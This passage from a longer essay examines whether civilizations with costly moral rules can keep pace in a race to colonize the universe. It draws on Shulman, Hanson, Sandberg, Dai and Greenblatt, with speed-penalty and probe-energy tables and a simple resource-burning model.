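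The cost of a rule can also change as competitors come and go. In Blume and Easley's 2002 model, firms invest their retained earnings, and prices depend on which firms own the capital. A firm's relative profitability therefore shifts as the others grow or shrink. Inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones, and the process may never settle down. For instance, as more producers turned to forced labour, the price of their goods might fall until forced labour was barely profitable, but the producers that refused to use it might all have closed by then.

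The three communities could protect the costly rule by sharing their gains every year, so that all of them grew at the same rate. Each would then grow about 0.37 percentage points a year slower than an unconstrained outsider, which is the average of their three separate gaps. After 500 years, the third community's size relative to the outsider would be 16 percent of what it was at the start, compared with 0.7 percent on its own. But the combined relative size of the three would also fall to 16 percent of its starting level, compared with 54 percent if each had kept its own gains.

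## Postponing costly aims until expansion ends

A competitor can also protect its growth rate by postponing a costly aim. A charity that wants to build hospitals can invest everything for fifty years and build them at the end. Until then, it grows as fast as an investor who wants only money. In 2012, the researcher Carl Shulman applied this idea to a much longer competition, a race to settle the universe.

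Shulman imagined two civilizations that start colonizing space from nearby stars at about the same time, with no other competitors. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If the Locusts inevitably took almost everything, little good could come of the universe's resources. But even an equal split could be half as good as the Eudaimonians having the whole universe. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts.

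In Shulman's argument, the fastest way to spread is probably to send self-replicating probes, which land near a star, build copies of themselves from local material and send the copies onward. Each probe needs an AI to run it, star maps and a library of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to create good lives once the expansion is over might add a billionth to that. They could consist only of an order to obey later commands from behind the frontier. Since the engines, factories and shielding would weigh far more than the data, Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might slow a probe by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind.

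Until the expansion ended, the Eudaimonians would behave much as the Locusts do. If dismantling one solar system for fuel helped them claim several more, they would dismantle it, because more of the universe would eventually support happy lives. As unclaimed galaxies ran out, burning resources would gain them less, and they would stop.

The economist Robin Hanson agreed in a reply that this could work, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. He also expected error-correcting codes to keep the instructions intact through any number of copies. Such codes prevent accidental changes but wouldn't stop a probe from deliberately revising its aims. Carlsmith worries that competition favours agents that at first want growth only as a means and then come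 to value it for its own sake.

### How small the speed penalty has to be

Shulman conceded that any speed penalty would be too much if reachable resources were unlimited. Suppose the slower civilization starts D light-years from its rival and loses a fraction ε of its speed. It leads by D light-years in the direction facing away from the rival, but the rival gains about ε light-years for every light-year travelled, so it catches up after about D/ε light-years. The slower civilization therefore keeps a sphere about D/ε across, which is a negligible share of an endless universe.

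The expansion of the universe limits how far a civilization can spread. Space between galaxies is stretching, so distant galaxies recede faster than near ones, and a probe launched today could never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, puts this distance at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light-years. The table shows the D/ε calculation for two civilizations that start ten light-years apart, as in Shulman's example.

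| Speed penalty | Share of the reachable universe for the slower civilization |
|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 49.9% |
| One part in ten billion | 44% |
| One part in a billion | 4% |
| One part in a hundred million | 0.004% |

A penalty of a trillionth is harmless, and Shulman expected random delays, such as collisions with meteorites, to matter far more. But with a penalty of a billionth, the Eudaimonians would lose most of what they could have had. A civilization can tolerate more delay when the starting points are farther apart. If the two civilizations began a billion light-years apart, the slower one could lose 1 percent of its speed and still get roughly 44 percent.

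Two groups that launch from the same planet have no such protection. If their probes are equally fast, whichever group leaves first arrives first everywhere. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk suggested that strategy-stealing could fail this way, since a race to launch could disadvantage people who want to reflect first. Waiting makes sense only if it leads to faster probes. By Sandberg's formula, a one-year wait is worthwhile on a trip of a billion light-years if it raises the probe's speed by a billionth of the speed of light.

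In Sandberg's simplest case, two groups launch probes from the same place at the same time, and the one with more resources makes each of its probes slightly faster and claims everything. A one-time loss of resources just before launch could therefore leave a group with nothing, even though its growth rate never fell.

### Goals that can wait and rules that cannot

The Eudaimonians keep up because creating happy lives is a goal that they can pursue almost as well late as early. If they devoted a fifth of their returns to it throughout the expansion, they would incur a rate loss, which in the earlier example of a finite race reduced relative size to a ten-billionth. By waiting, they incur only a small level loss or none.

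An agent can't postpone a side constraint until expansion ends, because the constraint forbids acts that the agent would commit during it. A civilization with a rule against creating suffering minds would break that rule by putting such minds in its probes, even if it stopped after ten billion years.

One commenter on Shulman's post worried that the probes might be sentient, and that a probe running out of energy might feel as if it were starving. Shulman replied that probes consist mostly of propulsion, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation, so even if their control programs felt as bad as possible, this would hardly change the total balance of happiness and suffering. His reply works for someone who aims to improve that balance, but someone with a side constraint against creating suffering minds would have to use probes that don't suffer, even if they were slower.

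How much a rule slows the expansion can depend on how often the probes stop. Suppose a civilization refuses to dismantle inhabited planets, so its probes spend a year checking each system for life before using it. If they travel near the speed of light in hops of 100 light-years, the checks slow them by about 1 percent. Against a rival that started ten light-years away and doesn't check, the civilization would keep a region only about a thousand light-years across. If its probes fly directly from home to every galaxy, the checks don't slow the expansion, because each probe has already reached its destination when it checks for life.

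Nobody knows whether probes could fly directly to distant galaxies or would have to stop along the way. Sandberg cites his earlier work with Stuart Armstrong, in which a civilization uses a small fraction of one solar system to send probes to every reachable galaxy. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, assumes that no probe can reliably travel even a million light-years in one trip. The rule about inhabited planets causes a rate loss under Hanson's assumption, but it may cause no loss at all if direct flights are possible.

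Some goals can't wait either. A civilization that cares about people already alive has to feed them while it expands. If their number stays fixed, this is a flat cost and therefore a level loss. But making every new settlement a good place to live from the start has a cost that grows with the civilization's territory.

Goals that can be postponed don't have to be postponed everywhere until expansion ends. Hanson points out that colonists can stay competitive at the frontier for a long time while diverting a tiny fraction of resources at settlements far behind it, because competition selects against this only weakly. He also expects the first settlers in a system to be able to repel later arrivals, so what a region is like long after the frontier has passed depends mainly on which colonists left people behind. On this view, the Eudaimonians could start creating good lives billions of years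 before the last galaxy was settled.

### Colonizers that burn what they pass

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked how colonists would behave if nobody could enforce a claim to an unsettled star and the first to arrive kept it. He assumed that colonists differ in their aims and that the race lasts long enough for the fastest to dominate the frontier.

Let N be the number of probes a colony launches and A the number it must launch for one to survive the journey on average. If N were larger than A, some colonists could launch a little earlier or fly a little farther, losing more probes but pulling ahead of everyone else. The frontier is stable only when nobody can do this, which means N equals A. Each colony there puts its resources into many probes, of which one survives on average. *The Great Filter*, an essay on why we see no aliens, similarly predicts that colonists who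 travel too slowly or linger too long will be outnumbered by others.

Hanson's model doesn't imply that the race would consume most of the universe, though his title suggests it. He compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched." Colonists in a hurry have little use for resources that take too long to exploit, such as most of a star's mass.

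A slower civilization might use resources that the first wave leaves behind. Hanson calculates that a second wave from the same origin, travelling at 79 percent of the first wave's speed, would have covered about half as much volume, because volume grows with the cube of distance. By the same arithmetic, a civilization whose scruples slowed it to 95 percent of the leaders' speed would have covered 86 percent as much. The slower civilization benefits only if the leaders have left no one to defend their claims.

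Carlsmith's locust-like agents might burn more thoroughly. In his example, they burn a galaxy to travel 1 percent faster to the next. A paperclip maximizer would hate to waste a galaxy this way, so it and a good civilization could agree not to. Locust-like agents have no reason to agree, and Carlsmith adds that they might also welcome an arms race because they love building weapons.

He does not assume that a universe full of such agents would be worthless. They would have to be clever enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and if consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence, they would be conscious. But he thinks a terrible outcome is likely enough that we shouldn't simply let the competition run.

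Anyone who wants to stop locust-like agents probably has to do it before they leave. In his 1998 email *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson told Wei Dai that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead of the frontier grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai suggested that neighbouring regions might race only at their borders and leave their interiors alone. Hanson doubted this would last long, but said it would take a model to tell.

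### The exchange between Dai and Greenblatt

Many years later, Dai cited Hanson's paper to argue that colonizing space is closer to a tragedy of the commons, where competitors waste a shared resource, than to the contest over a fixed total that Taylor's theorem assumes. Ryan Greenblatt, who also commented on Dai's post about strategy-stealing, disagreed. He guessed that a civilization could send a huge number of probes at close to maximum speed with a very small fraction of its resources, so burning more would hardly help. He said he wasn't very confident and hadn't looked into it seriously.

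Dai replied with an AI-generated argument that the energy needed to accelerate a probe rises without limit as the probe approaches the speed of light, so overtaking a fast rival would take vastly more resources. A third participant objected that even a large increase in energy would add too little speed to matter. Dai agreed that this seemed right but said a civilization could still gain by sending more colony ships and warships.

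He illustrated this with a model in which two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. If one burns a and the other burns b, the first ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

The first term is what remains of its original half, and the second is its share of the new galaxy. Each player does best by burning a quarter of a galaxy, or half its holdings. They split the new galaxy equally and end up with 0.75 galaxies each. If they had agreed to split it without a contest, each would have had a full galaxy.

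Each player burns half of what it had, but together they lose only a quarter of the two galaxies. If ten new galaxies were at stake, both players would burn everything they started with, yet together they would lose only one of the eleven galaxies. The waste would be much greater if they then burned each new galaxy to win the next, as might happen if probes could travel only in short hops.

If one player is locust-like and burns its whole half of the first galaxy, the good player does best by burning about 0.21 galaxies. The good player then gets 29 percent of the second galaxy and keeps 0.29 of the first, for a total of 0.59, while the locust-like player gets 0.71. If many more galaxies lie ahead, then by Shulman's reasoning, the good player should burn more now and save later.

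Another participant, who had spent time on the question, gave about a 30 percent probability that an uncoordinated race would squander most of the galaxy's resources. This participant also noted that Hanson's papers never estimate what fraction colonists would lose. It could be less than a millionth if, for example, they used only the light that stars emit during the race.

### Speed, numbers and defence

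Physics limits how many resources a race for speed can waste. Sandberg supposes that a civilization turns a fraction f of its resources into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. The probes then travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. The last column of the table ignores the expansion of the universe.

| Mass converted to energy per kilogram of probe | Speed, relative to light | Delay behind light over a billion light-years |
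|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 86.6% | 155 million years |
| 9 kg | 99.5% | 5 million years |
| 99 kg | 99.995% | 50,000 years |
| 999 kg | 99.99995% | 500 years |

Above 99 percent of the speed of light, using roughly ten times as much energy cuts a probe's remaining delay relative to light to a hundredth. A probe already travelling at 99.5 percent can't get Carlsmith's 1 percent boost, however much energy it uses. This supports Greenblatt but doesn't settle the matter. A tiny difference in speed can still decide a race between neighbours, so diminishing returns stop the burning of resources only if something else makes extra speed useless.

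Dust and radiation may limit how fast probes can travel. At high speed, a dust grain explodes on impact, and the thin gas between stars acts like a beam of protons. Sandberg estimates that at 87 percent of the speed of light, this beam delivers 46 kilowatts to each square metre of a probe's front. Once both sides reach the highest speed their probes can survive, neither can go faster by burning more resources.

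Reaching that limit might take a negligible part of the universe. A single solar system could supply the energy to launch the probes at 87 percent of light speed, and the most extreme limit Sandberg considers would require about a hundred million times as much. He counts about 10^22 stars within reach, so a hundred million solar systems would be a tiny fraction of the total. Probes also have to brake on arrival, and to stop from 99.5 percent of light speed, even a perfect rocket needs a launch mass of about 20 kilograms for each kilogram it delivers. This strengthens Dai's point about the resources required, but the total would still be far less than most of the stars.

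Extra probes could waste far more. Sandberg compares them to lottery tickets. If both sides are already at the speed limit, each additional probe gives its owner another chance of arriving first, and sending more can consume any amount of resources. Dai's formula fits this case because each player's share of the new galaxy equals its share of the total effort. But if nearly every probe arrives on schedule, a second one adds almost nothing.

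Sandberg's analysis of collisions suggests that routes will usually be either safe enough that a few probes suffice or so dangerous that a civilization must send huge numbers of small ones. Dai's model is most plausible for the dangerous routes, or where ships fight for a system when they arrive.

Whether settlers can defend what they have claimed matters at least as much. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave defence perhaps an 80 percent chance of having the advantage in space, and concluded that leaving locust-like agents unconstrained would lose about 20 percent of the expected value. This estimate assumes that the loss is negligible if defence has the advantage and total if it doesn't. It leaves out any galaxies the locusts reach first, which they could keep more easily if defence is strong.

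Defenders may have the advantage because attackers have to cross enormous distances, while settlers who arrived first can protect themselves with a small part of their resources. Sandberg adds that settlers could destroy their resources rather than surrender them, so an invader would not recover the resources it used in the attack. He makes an exception for invaders that want something other than resources. This could include locust-like agents if they only want to see a galaxy burn, since settlers who burned their own resources would be giving them what they want.

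The case against defence is that the most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge an attack. Attackers might also be able to make stars explode or trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of space that would destroy everything it reached. The commenter who favoured defence put the chance that vacuum decay can be triggered at perhaps 40 percent, but treated it as a separate danger because nobody would gain resources from it.

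The answer also determines how much a civilization would lose by following a rule against conquest. If defending a system takes few resources, conquest isn't worthwhile, and a civilization loses nothing by renouncing it. If attacking takes few resources, a ruthless rival can capture one system after another, using each to capture the next. A civilization that uses force only in defence can't do the same.
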